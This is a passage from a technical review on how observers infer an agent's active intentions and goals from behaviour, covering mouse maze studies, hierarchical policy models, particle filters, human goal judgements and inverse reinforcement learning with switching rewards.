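4. If it goes on along the bar, it slightly prefers turning into the stem to going straight.

The simulated mouse remembers only its latest movement and has no map, destination or record of where it has been. The researchers measured how efficiently it explored by counting how many visits to dead ends it took to find 32 different ones, half the total, and dividing 32 by that count. A perfect explorer scores 1, real mice averaged 0.39 and a random walker scores 0.23. The simulated mouse reached about 87% of the real mice's efficiency.

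The biases also produced an apparent preference for certain places. Real mice visited the outer dead ends 2.2 times as often as the inner ones, and the simulated mouse visited them 1.97 times as often. Most of this pattern follows from the turning rules, but someone who assumed that mice go where they want to be might have inferred that they like the edge of the maze.

The four biases were nearly identical in all the mice, thirsty or not, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest they may be innate. The biases show that efficient, history-dependent behaviour can come from simple rules about the last movement, but not that exploring mice have no goals. They leave 13% of the efficiency unexplained, a more complex model did no better, and the mice may have had a longer memory that these measurements missed. Reward models fitted to the same recordings give a different account.

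### Changing one thing at a time

The explanations often predict the same undisturbed behaviour but different behaviour after a change. The table compares three ways a trained animal might find water in a maze.

| Change | Pursuing a goal | Repeating learned turns | Following marks in the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual path | Takes another path to the water | Makes the usual turns and goes wrong | Loses the trail |
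| Start somewhere else | Heads for the water | Makes the usual turns and ends up elsewhere | Follows the trail if it finds it |
| Rotate the maze but not the water | Reaches the water | Reaches the water | Goes to where the marks now lead |
| Move the water while the animal watches | Changes course | Carries on | Carries on |

Rosenberg and colleagues tried the third change. A mouse might have found the water by following its own scent, which would make the scent an unrecorded part of the state. After four mice had learned the route, they turned the maze through 180 degrees, so any scent marks now led to the opposite dead end. Three mice went to the water first, and the fourth went there after one visit to the opposite end. After the rotation, visits to the opposite end rose by a factor of 1.8 and the mice collected about 30% fewer rewards. But they still visited the water port five times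 as often as the opposite end, so they weren't relying on scent alone.

As the table shows, rotation can't distinguish a goal from a learned sequence of turns. Rosenberg and colleagues found some evidence for a sequence. The dead end opposite the water was one of the thirsty mice's most popular destinations, and a mouse would end up there if it got the first turn wrong and the rest right. But the mice later took direct paths to the water from many parts of the maze, and a single sequence of turns would not work from all of them.

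Their first trips home are also hard to explain as habits. Most mice started from a dead end at the deepest level of the maze and went straight to the exit without having practised the route. They mostly didn't retrace their steps, since the way in and the way out often shared only the central junction. Blocking a corridor would be less informative in this maze, because without loops there is no other path to find.

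Moving a goal can be a misleading test if the agent is committed. Many of Cheng and colleagues' players kept heading for a restaurant after it had become the worse choice, as an agent acting from habit might. Unlike such an agent, they adjusted their route after the drift. A good test therefore disrupts the agent's means as well as changing the value of its goal, and checks whether the agent sticks to the means or the goal.

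The observer could distinguish the two descriptions by changing the corridor, though not from any recording. Suppose the observer adds a sixth cell at the right-hand end while the agent is moving right. If the agent keeps going right until it touches a wall, it will continue to cell 6. If it wants something in cell 5, it will stop there.

An observer who suspects a particular hidden variable can try to record it. If the suspicion is right and nothing else is missing, the past will stop improving predictions once the variable is added to the state, as happens with the puck when velocity is added. This shows that the variable carries the relevant information, but not that it controls what the agent does. To show control, someone has to change the variable while keeping everything else the same.

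*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on an AI agent that plays interactive puzzle games. The agent keeps its plan in a separate store that the researchers can switch off. By the researchers' measure, the agent never abandoned its plan with the store on, but did so at essentially every opportunity with it off, while another kind of error stayed at zero. In this system, the stored plan clearly controls whether the agent persists. The comparison covers only one game with three runs per condition, and abandonment could not be measured in one of the runs without the store. The experiment was also unusually easy to carry out because the designers had put the plan in a known place.

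## How can an observer work out which intention is active?

An observer can infer which option an agent is running by using Bayes' rule to update a belief over the options after every move. This works if the observer knows which options the agent has, when each one may stop and how the agent selects the next.

### Updating the belief after each move

One formula covers the whole belief update, both the weighting of each option by how well it predicted the move and the allowance for stopping and reselection. If b(o) is the old belief in option o and the agent has moved from s to s′, the new belief in option o′ is proportional to

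Σ_o b(o) p(s′ | s, o) [(1 − β_o(s′)) 1(o′ = o) + β_o(s′) μ(o′ | s′)].

This is the transition probability of the pair process, weighted by the old belief. With n options, the observer has to compute at most n² products per step, however long the record is.

In the five-cell corridor, option R usually steps right until cell 5, and option L usually steps left until cell 1. Suppose the observer first sees the agent in cell 3, considers the two options equally likely, and then watches the agent move to cells 4, 3, 4 and 5.

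| Cell | Belief in R on arrival | Belief in R at that moment, judged after the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first step to the right is four times as likely under R as under L, so the belief in R rises to 0.8. The step back is four times as likely under L, so the belief in R falls back to 0.5.

When the agent steps right into cell 5, the observer's belief in R first rises from 0.8 to 0.94, because a step to the right is evidence for R. The belief then drops to 0, because L must now be active. If R was active, it stops in cell 5 and the agent selects L, and if L was active, it continues. The observer would reach the same certainty from any starting odds, so a poor initial guess does no harm after the first visit to an end.

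The last column estimates which option was active earlier, given everything the observer has seen since. Statisticians call this smoothing, and they call the estimate made on arrival filtering. Its first four values are the same because neither option can stop in an inner cell. The agent's behaviour after reaching cell 5 cannot change these values, because L is active from then on whichever option brought the agent there.

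### The Abstract Hidden Markov Model

With more levels, the observer has to infer a whole stack of active policies. Bui and colleagues designed the Abstract Hidden Markov Model for this purpose. It describes an agent that follows a policy hierarchy, and an observer who may see the agent's state only through noisy measurements. At each time step it has four kinds of variable:

- the state s;
- the policy πᵏ that is active at each level k, where level 0 is the action;
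- a stopping variable eᵏ for each level, which is true if πᵏ stops at this step;
- the observation, whose probabilities depend on the state alone.

The policies stop and select replacements by the usual rules of a policy hierarchy. Stopping begins at the bottom and never skips a level, so the highest level that has stopped, l, determines all the stopping variables.

The central result about this model is an independence theorem. For any level k, if the observer knows which policy is active at that level and the state and time at which it started, then the policies above level k are independent of the policies below it and of the current state.

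A higher policy affects a lower one only by selecting the policy in between. Once a plan has selected the policy for leaving a room by the south door, the agent's moves in the room depend on that policy and on chance. The plan has no further influence until the policy stops.

All three pieces of knowledge are necessary. Suppose two top-level policies both send the agent out of a room by the south door, but one brings it in from the west and the other from the east. An observer who doesn't know where the agent came in can learn something about the top-level policy by seeing it near the west wall. Or suppose both policies bring the agent in by the same door, one at step 5 and the other at step 15. At step 16, an agent already halfway across the room probably came in at step 5, so its position is evidence about the top-level policy.

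### When the belief forms a chain

An observer who knows the agent's past states and stopping levels can work out when and where every active policy started. The theorem then applies at every level at once. The belief forms a chain in which each level is linked only to its neighbours. To describe it, the observer needs only the probabilities of the top-level policies, the probabilities of each level-(K − 1) policy given each top-level policy, and so on down to the action and the state.

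In the eight-room building, 48 combinations of policies can be active in a single cell. The chain requires 28 numbers: 4 for the top-level policies, 4 × 3 for the wing policies given each top-level policy, and 3 × 4 for the room policies given each wing policy. The difference is modest here, but the chain grows linearly with the number of levels, while the list of combinations grows exponentially. With ten levels and four policies at each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, but the chain requires only 4 + 9 × 16 = 148 numbers.

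The building suits this method because every policy stops exactly when the agent leaves the region it covers, whether a room or a wing. Anyone who sees the agent's cell therefore knows what has stopped, but not which policy has taken over.

Suppose the agent walks from one room of the north wing into another. Its room policy has stopped, but its wing policy is still running. The agent can leave the wing through the central door, entrance A or entrance B. Given the door the agent has just used, the observer assigns these exits probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In the new room, an agent heading for the central door would choose the south door, and one heading for A would choose the west door. An agent heading for B would choose the south or east door with equal probability. The observer therefore assigns probabilities of 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75 to the room policy for the south door, 0.2 to the one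 for the west door and 0.05 to the one for the east door.

The agent then takes a few steps that are twelve times as likely under the west-door policy as under either of the others. The belief in the west door rises from 0.2 to (12 × 0.2) / (12 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.75. Only an agent heading for A would choose that door, so the belief in A also rises to 0.75, while the belief in the central door falls to 0.22 and the belief in B to 0.03. The new belief in A then changes the odds of the four top-level policies.

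In general, the observer updates the chain in two stages. First, they revise the probabilities at each level, working upwards from the state, to fit the new state and the pattern of stopping. Then they keep the revised probabilities for the policies that continue and fill in the levels below from the selection rules. The work is proportional to the number of levels that have stopped. If the chance of stopping falls exponentially with each level up, as Bui and colleagues assume, the average work per step stays below a fixed limit, even in a very tall hierarchy.

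### When the observer can't tell what has stopped

A camera may record someone in a doorway as being on the wrong side of the threshold, so the observer can't be sure whether the room policy has stopped. Even with a perfect view, the observer faces the same doubt if policies can stop at random in the middle of a room.

Each possible history of states and stopping levels has its own chain, and the correct belief is the average of these chains, each weighted by the probability of its history. An average of chains is generally not a chain, just as height and income can be unrelated within each of two groups but related when the groups are combined. An exact method must therefore keep a probability for every combination of policies.

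A particle filter avoids this by following a limited number of guesses, called particles. In its plain form each particle is a complete guess, with a state and a policy for every level, so the filter has more to guess as the hierarchy gets taller. Bui and colleagues guess only the states and the stopping levels, and keep an exact chain for each particle. At every step, their filter does the following:

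1. For each particle, it draws a new state and stopping level, using that particle's chain and the new observation.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the probability that its chain gave to the observation.
3. It updates the particle's chain exactly, as if the guessed history were true.
4. To estimate the probability of a policy, it averages the answers from all the chains, using the weights.

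The filter also resamples from time to time, copying particles with large weights and dropping those with small ones, so that errors don't build up.

This is a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter, named after a theorem in statistics. Let r be the part of the hidden history that the filter guesses, and f the quantity it wants to estimate. The variance of f divides into two parts:

Var(f) = Var(E[f | r]) + E[Var(f | r)].

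A filter that samples every variable is affected by both parts. Calculating the average of f exactly for each r removes the second part. The number of variables to sample at each step is also the same whether the hierarchy has three levels or thirty.

The guessed variables do not form a Markov sequence, for the same reason that the states alone don't. Each particle therefore needs its chain to draw the next guess, as well as to calculate how probable each policy is.

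*Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025) divides the inference the other way round. It uses particles for an agent's hidden intent and tracks the agent's continuous movement with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy measurements.

### A simulated building and a real laboratory

Bui and colleagues tested their filter first in the eight-room building. They set the policies' probabilities by hand, simulated an agent moving through the building, and added noise that could place it in any neighbouring cell. As the observations arrived, the filter estimated which building exit, wing exit and room door the agent was heading for. They compared it with a particle filter that also sampled the policies. They ran each filter 50 times at each number of particles.

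They measured error by how much the estimated probabilities of the top-level policies varied between runs. With N particles, the standard deviation was about 0.055/√N for their filter and 0.26/√N for the plain one. Reducing it to 0.01 took about 30 particles with their filter and about 680 with the plain one. Each particle in their filter took about twice as long to process, but the filter still reached the same variance in about an eighth of the computing time.

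This shows that the filter gives consistent answers with little computation, but not how well the model describes a real agent, because the simulated agent followed exactly the policies the observer assumed.

For the second test, they used six fixed cameras to track people in a corridor, two offices and a computer-vision lab. They divided this area into seven small regions, including the areas around a Linux server, another server and a printer, and again gave the hierarchy three levels. The bottom-level policies included using the Linux server, passing by it, and walking around the lab. The two top-level policies were leaving by the left or right end of the corridor. The cameras supplied about two positions per second, and two ordinary computers of the time processed them as they arrived. The filter was about five times as efficient as the plain one.

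As the first of the two people walked towards the left exit, the probability that he meant to use it rose. It then stayed level while he was in the lab. The hierarchy had only one middle-level policy for the lab, which the agent would follow whichever exit it meant to use, so nothing he did there was evidence about the exit. The probability fell when he left the lab and turned right into an office, then rose towards 1 when he came out and turned left.

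When the first person was near the Linux server, the filter initially gave equal probability to his using it and to his passing by. The longer he stood still, the higher the probability it gave to his using the server. The second person wandered about the lab, and the filter classified this as walking around rather than heading for a particular place.

In these cases the inferences agree with what the people appeared to be doing. However, the researchers wrote the list of possible behaviours themselves, and two trajectories are too few to estimate how often the system would be right.

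### Policies with internal memory

Someone who visits the server, then the printer, and then goes home may cross the same patch of floor three times, so their position doesn't show which destination comes next. A policy for the whole visit that selects the next destination from the current state alone can't represent this plan.

One remedy is to include the agent's progress in the state, but every nested plan then multiplies the number of states. Bui and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation for plans that run a fixed sequence of m lower policies. The plan's stopping variable, normally just true or false, takes a value from 1 to m + 1. Values up to m show how far the sequence has got, and m + 1 means it has finished.

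In 2003 Hung Bui generalised the idea in the Abstract Hidden Markov Memory Model. Each policy has an internal memory that it updates in a Markov way, so the new contents depend on the old contents and not on anything earlier. The policy uses its memory and the current state to select the policy below it. In the example, the memory could have three values: server next, printer next, and leave. Adding memory lets the model represent many more kinds of plan, and a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter still works for it.

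The observer now has to infer the contents of the agent's memory as well as the active policy, which can add another source of ambiguity. A person walking away from the server may be going to the printer as planned, or may have a different plan that doesn't include the printer.

### How people infer goals from movement

If a woman stops in the street, turns and runs the other way, an observer can explain it in at least three ways. She may be moving erratically towards the same goal as before, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned these explanations into models of an observer and compared the models with people's judgements.

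All their models assume that an agent prefers short routes to its goal but sometimes makes a poor move. They use a planning algorithm to calculate how likely each move is under each goal. The Abstract Hidden Markov Model needs these probabilities in advance, from a designer or from recorded behaviour, whereas a planning model can supply them for a maze it has never encountered. The models differ in what they assume about goals:

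- The fixed-goal model assumes one goal throughout and attributes every detour to noise.
- The changing-goal model lets the goal change after each move with probability γ.
- The subgoal model allows an intermediate destination on the way to the final goal.
- The last-move model uses only the latest move. It is the changing-goal model with γ = 1, and corresponds to an agent whose options all last one step.

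In the first experiment, 16 people watched films of a dot moving through a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the dot's way, sometimes with a gap in it. The researchers described the dot as an intelligent alien. There were 99 films, and each paused partway so that the viewers could rate how likely each goal was.

In the second, another 16 people saw each path up to its last pause and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point, which is the smoothing problem from the corridor. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's average ratings, corrected for overfitting.

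| Judgement | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the last-move model matched people's ratings almost as well as the changing-goal model, because on most paths the latest move and the whole path suggest the same goal. The two models' predictions differed on paths past a wall with a gap. The short way to B, in the lower right corner, led through the gap. When the alien went round the wall and then made a move that suited A and B equally, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-move model gave them about equal probabilities.

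If the alien then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, because it gave the earlier detour as much weight as the recent turn. The changing-goal model matched both judgements. It fitted best with γ = 0.25, which lets an observer use older moves as evidence but disregard them when newer ones conflict.

In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models had to give the same answer for every point on a path, but people's answers varied. The best value of γ rose to 0.65. Baker and colleagues suggest that the task itself may have encouraged people to think of changing goals. They also told these viewers that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go.

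The third experiment reversed the ranking. Some aliens repeatedly passed through the same unmarked square on the way to their goal, even from different starting points. People concluded that the alien wanted to visit that square and would do so again. They were more confident when the detour was longer and after seeing more examples. When a wall explained the detour, they did not infer a subgoal. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes instead of a return to the same square.

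The difference matters for hierarchical agents, whose options may change in ways that are far from random. In the eight-room building, an agent's room policy changes at every doorway while its top-level policy stays the same. The changing-goal model can track the changes in room policy but can't represent the constant top-level policy behind them.

Baker and colleagues also calculated how well each model explained the aliens' paths. The changing-goal model best explained the paths in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model best explained those in the third, the same pattern as with people's judgements. People may therefore infer what kind of goals an agent has as well as which goal it is pursuing now.

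The researchers designed the paths and no alien had a goal, so the experiments measure how people interpret movement, not how often they are right. The viewers also knew from the instructions that they were watching an intelligent agent, so they didn't have to decide whether it had goals.

### Goals that change without warning

An observer who assumes a fixed goal can become too confident to notice a change. Suppose the corridor is so long that the agent never reaches an end, and that R and L each stop with probability 1/10 at every step, after which the agent selects either with equal probability. Each step to the right multiplies the odds of R by 4, but the observer then moves the probability of R a tenth of the way back to 1/2. This keeps it from rising above about 0.93, however many steps the agent takes to the right. If the agent then starts going left, L becomes more probable after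 two steps. An observer who thought the option was fixed would give R odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one, after ten steps to the right, and would need to see ten steps to the left before the odds were even again.

Much recent work on robots and surveillance still assumes a single goal. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, allow the goal to switch at any step. They also infer how directly the target moves. If δ(x, y) is the cost of the cheapest path from x to y, the probability that a target heading for g moves from x to x′ is proportional to

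exp(−α [δ(x, x′) + δ(x′, g) − δ(x, g)]).

The expression in square brackets is the extra distance the move adds to the journey. A target with a large α nearly always takes a shortest path, and one with a small α wanders. At each step, the observer allows for the target having switched goals, then weights each goal by how well it predicts the new position, averaging over the possible values of α.

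Yin and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated trajectories across a grid of 81 by 61 points with obstacles and 45 candidate goals. The target chose a new goal after a random interval of 30 to 100 steps, and its directness could change at the same time. Four versions of the observer tracked it:

| Observer | Average probability given to the true goal | Accuracy in predicting position |
|---|---|---|
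| Fixed goal, fixed α | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Fixed goal, inferred α | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Switching goal, fixed α | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Switching goal, inferred α | 0.34 | 0.61 |

(Accuracy is the share of predictions in which the target was in the area the observer considered most likely, averaged over the next 20 steps.)

Most of the improvement came from allowing the goal to switch. Inferring α while holding the goal fixed didn't help identify the goal, because the observer mistook a change of destination for erratic movement. The fixed-goal model of Baker and colleagues has the same weakness.

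Even the best observer gave the true goal an average probability of only about a third, compared with 0.02 for an even guess among the 45 goals. This is because several goals often lie in the same direction, and the observer needs a few steps after each switch to recognise the new goal. The simulated targets also moved according to the same formula the observer uses, and real targets may not.

The model of Yin and colleagues has a simpler rule for switching goals than an option has for stopping. The target is equally likely to switch wherever it is, even at its goal, whereas an option can stop at its goal and continue everywhere else. An observer who knows the option's stopping rule can expect a change when the agent reaches its goal and be slower to infer one before then.

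*WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) addresses the related problem of inferring a goal from the first part of a continuous movement, which may suit several goals equally well. The method generates possible movements towards each candidate goal and reweights them by Bayes' rule as the real movement unfolds. In the paper's tests, it kept several goals open while the movement was ambiguous, whereas other methods settled on one goal or became overconfident.

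*GRAML* (2025) addresses what it calls dynamic goal recognition, meaning that the list of candidate goals changes from one problem to the next, not that the agent changes its goal during a movement. It trains a neural network to place sequences of behaviour that lead to the same goal close together. One example of behaviour leading to a new goal can be enough to add that goal to the list, and the program assigns later sequences to the goal whose example is closest.

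## How are an agent's goals learned when nobody has labelled them?

The belief update needs a list of options, and Bui and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. Without such a list, an observer must learn from the recordings both what the goals are and when the agent switches between them. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for rewards that would explain the recorded actions. Recent methods can divide long recordings of mice and robot arms into stretches with different, recognisable goals. But several sets of goals usually fit the same recording, and the model that predicts best doesn't always recover the goals best.

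### One reward for the whole recording

The observer first has to assume how the agent acts on its reward. A common assumption is that the agent usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, with probabilities

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and the best action at every later step:

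Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the logarithm of the odds of one action against another equals the difference between their Q values, so an observer can estimate the odds from recorded behaviour and work back to the reward. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this method that solves a set of linear equations for each state.

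Suppose an observer applies this method to the five-cell corridor without knowing that the agent has two options. Let r(c) be the reward for entering cell c. In the long run, the agent leaves cell 2 to the right 20 times for every 17 times to the left, so entering cell 3 must be worth ln(20/17) ≈ 0.16 more than entering cell 1. The rewards after that are the same in both cases, because the only move from cell 1 is back to cell 2, and that move is as good as any from cell 3. So r(3) exceeds r(1) by 0.16, and by symmetry it exceeds r(5) by the same amount. The observer wrongly concludes that the agent slightly prefers the middle, which it only passes through on its way to the ends.

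The result is very different if the observer can separate the moves made under option R. Under R, the agent is four times as likely to go right as left in every inner cell. At γ = 0.9, r(5) exceeds r(3) by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, while r(3) exceeds r(1) by only 0.14, so most of the reward is at the right-hand end. The moves under L give the mirror image.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar blend in a simulation. Their agent crosses a five-by-five grid towards the far corner but sometimes gives up and turns back. When they fitted a single reward, the resulting policy mixed the two goals but was closer to the first.

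### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when an agent has only one goal, its reward can't be fully inferred from its behaviour. The corridor agent alternates between odd and even cells whatever it does, so a bonus for every even cell would not change its choices. This bonus is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. After discounting, the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state cancels the amount added when it entered, so the ranking of routes stays the same.

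Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain that only two kinds of change to the reward leave a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy the same. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. So if the observer's model of behaviour is right, the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

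Skalse and Abate then ask what happens if the model is wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies in the same order. They call a model robust to an error if the inferred reward always stays within a chosen distance of the true one. Their analysis suggests that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

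This is a worst-case criterion, so it doesn't show that the errors are usually large. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models produced large errors and more accurate models produced smaller ones. The paper also notes that the error matters less if the purpose is only to copy the agent's behaviour. A reward that misrepresents what the agent wants may still help a program imitate it.

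An observer may assume the wrong discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an agent following R seems to want to reach cell 5. An observer who assumed γ = 0 would calculate from the same moves that each cell is worth 1.39 more than the cell two places to its left, as if the agent enjoyed every step to the right.

If the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, the model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance. The observer can set

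r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max ln π(a′ | s′).

Then Q(s, a) equals ln π(a | s), which reproduces the policy exactly. Some reward would explain even the behaviour of the simulated mouse with four turning biases, provided the state included its last move. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the agent was pursuing a reward.

Skalse and Abate also cite a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that when the reward and the model of behaviour are learned from the same data by favouring the simplest pair overall, degenerate solutions are always available. The methods below avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, and learning only its rewards and how it switches between them.

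### A reward that changes gradually

In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), Ashwood, Jha and Pillow write the reward at time t as a weighted sum:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_k(t) u_k(s).

Each u_k is a "goal map" that assigns a reward to every state. The weight α_k(t) sets how much map u_k counts at time t. Each weight changes by a small random amount at each step, so each goal's influence rises and falls gradually.

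They fitted this model to the labyrinth recordings of Rosenberg and colleagues. Because the mice's behaviour varied so much, they used a clustering program to select 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice, and held back 40 for testing. Two reward maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water port and one with a high reward at the exit. The water had the higher reward for about the first six seconds of a trip, and the exit did after that. For the mice that weren't thirsty, the two maps were an exit map and an "explore" map with rewards in many parts of the maze. The model predicted the held-out trips much better than models with a fixed reward.

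All the trips share the same weights, so a mouse that reaches the water late has the same goals at each second as one that reaches it early. Once the weights have been fitted, a mouse in this model chooses its next move using only its position and the time. This resembles the memoryless rule of Derman and Strauch, which used the state and the time step. The mouse's goals change, but if an observer knows the time and the current state, the rest of the mouse's past doesn't help predict its next move.

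### Switching between separate rewards

Zhu and colleagues assume instead that the agent has one intention at a time and that each intention has its own fixed reward. At each step, the agent changes from intention z to intention z′ with a probability that depends only on z. In terms of options, each option's chance of stopping is the same in every state, and the choice of the next option doesn't depend on the state.

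The observer knows neither the rewards nor the times of the switches. Expectation-maximisation estimates both by alternating between them:

1. Start with a guess at the rewards and the switching probabilities.
2. Use the whole recording to calculate how likely each intention was at each step. This is the smoothing calculation from the corridor.
3. Estimate the switching probabilities again from the expected number of switches of each kind.
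4. Estimate each reward again, counting each move in proportion to the probability that the agent made it under that intention. If R has a probability of 0.94 at some step, the move counts as 0.94 of a move under R and 0.06 of a move under L.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

As with options, the agent's behaviour in this model is usually non-Markov even though switching is memoryless. Non-Markov behaviour is therefore not evidence that switching itself depends on the past.

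In the simulated grid, the agent had a 30% chance of changing its goal each time it ran into a barrier, and a 50% chance of giving up at the eighth step if it had not yet reached its goal. With two intentions, the switching model predicted held-out moves better than the gradual model, and it correctly estimated how often the agent had given up by each step.

Zhu and colleagues measured how far each state's value under the learned policy was from its value under the true policy. For the original goal, this error was 5.58 for the switching model and 2.97 for the gradual model at its best setting, but the gradual model did poorly on the goal of giving up.

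Zhu and colleagues conclude from this and from the labyrinth data that intentions change in steps rather than smoothly. However, their method also predicted the simulated agent better when both models had only one fixed reward, so part of its advantage comes from how it estimates rewards. Their method also infers the switches separately for each recording, whereas the gradual model uses the same time course for all recordings.

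Zhu and colleagues chose two intentions for the thirsty mice, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They called them "thirsty" and "tired". In another experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which worked at any time. The criterion supported both two and three intentions, and the researchers chose three because they made more biological sense. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time under the intention called "exploitation", 64% under "disengaged" and 56% under "exploration".

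### Switching that depends on where the agent is

The corridor agent switches from R to L only in cell 5. It switches about once in six steps on average, but a model with a single switching probability has to allow for a switch in any cell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a model in which the probability of the next intention depends on the state as well as on the current intention. SWIRL can therefore learn that an agent tends to change its goal at the water port. Its switching rule has the same form as the rule for stopping an option and selecting a new one, apart from a small difference in timing.

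SWIRL can also let the reward depend on the last few states. In a simulated five-by-five grid, an agent alternated between going home and going for water, and it received water only once per visit. It gained a reward by arriving at the water or leaving it, but not by staying there. Ke and colleagues generated 200 recordings of 500 steps, fitted four versions of the model to 80% of them and tested each version on the rest. The two versions with state-dependent switching reliably identified which goal the agent was pursuing. Only the version whose reward also depended on the previous state recovered the rewards accurately.

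They then fitted the model to 238 recordings of the thirsty mice, each 500 steps long. It divided the recordings into stretches of going to the water, going home and exploring. The labyrinth's port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, and the reward inferred for the exploring mode reflected this limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 0.7 for arriving at the port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving.

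Adding the previous state to the reward improved the predictions, and adding two or three earlier states improved them further. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse that doesn't know the whole maze relies on where it has been. But the turning biases that Rosenberg and colleagues found could also explain the improvement, because a model can represent them only if its reward depends on earlier states. The better predictions therefore show that the last few positions matter within each mode, but not that the mouse values particular sequences of places.

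In a third test, on mice moving freely in an empty arena, adding memory to the reward made predictions worse. Each state was one of nine kinds of movement, such as walking, sniffing or grooming. Ke and colleagues think the cause may be how they prepared the data. They merged repeated movements and dropped rare ones, so the time between states varied. They also suggest that the behaviour has only Markov dependence. That can be true only within each mode, because their best model still switched between five hidden modes, which would generally make the full sequence of movements non-Markov.

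The original experimenters had also measured dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards, so the inferred rewards could be checked against something other than behaviour. The inferred rewards had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with dopamine levels in two of the modes, but only 0.04, 0.18 and 0.27 in the other three.

### Switching that depends on the past

A mouse may give up on a goal because it has failed several times, not because of where it is now. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, drop the assumption that switching is memoryless. In their model, PRISM, a recurrent neural network reads the recording step by step and gives each intention z a weight f_z. The probability that the agent took action a in state s under that intention is then

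w_z = f_z π_z(a | s) / Σ f_y π_y(a | s),

where the sum runs over all intentions y. Expectation-maximisation alternates between calculating these probabilities and updating the network and the rewards. The network's memory carries all the dependence between steps, so the model can treat each step separately once it has the network's output. The work per step grows in proportion to the number of intentions, rather than with its square as in the method of Zhu and colleagues.

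| Model | What determines the agent's reward | Goals found in the thirsty mice |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | The time since the trip began | Water, home |
| Markov chain over intentions | An intention that depends on the previous one | Water, home |
| SWIRL | An intention that depends on the previous one and the state, plus recent states | Water, home, exploring |
| PRISM | An intention that depends on the history, through a network | Water, home, exploring |

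(Zhu and colleagues' names for water and home are "thirsty" and "tired".)

In all four models, the agent plans as if its current reward will never change. For example, a mouse heading for the water does not consider that it will soon want to go home.

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent that becomes frustrated. The agent crosses a five-by-five grid towards the far corner, but may switch to heading back when it meets a barrier. A hidden counter c goes up by 1 at each barrier, and the chance of switching is 0.15c, capped at 0.9. The chance is therefore 15% at the first barrier and 30% at the second. If the agent switches, the counter returns to zero.

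An agent with a constant 30% chance of switching goals at each barrier would be about as likely as the frustrated agent to keep its goal past three barriers (34% compared with 33%). But at the fourth barrier, its chance of switching would still be 30%, while the frustrated agent's would be 60%. The frustrated agent's position, goal and counter together still form a Markov process. The network's advantage is that the analyst doesn't need to know in advance what to count.

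On 1,024 simulated recordings, PRISM scored best on held-out data, and the Markov-chain model was a close second. The table shows the errors in the recovered state values.

| Model | Error for the original goal | Error for giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Markov chain over intentions | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Single reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

According to the paper's text, PRISM has the lowest error for both goals, but the single reward did better on the original goal. PRISM's advantage over the Markov chain on that goal is also smaller than the variation between PRISM's own test runs. The Markov chain leaves out both the barriers and the agent's frustration, and the comparison doesn't include a model like SWIRL, which could have learned that switches happen at barriers. The results therefore can't show how much the network's memory contributed.

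### Do better predictions mean better goals?

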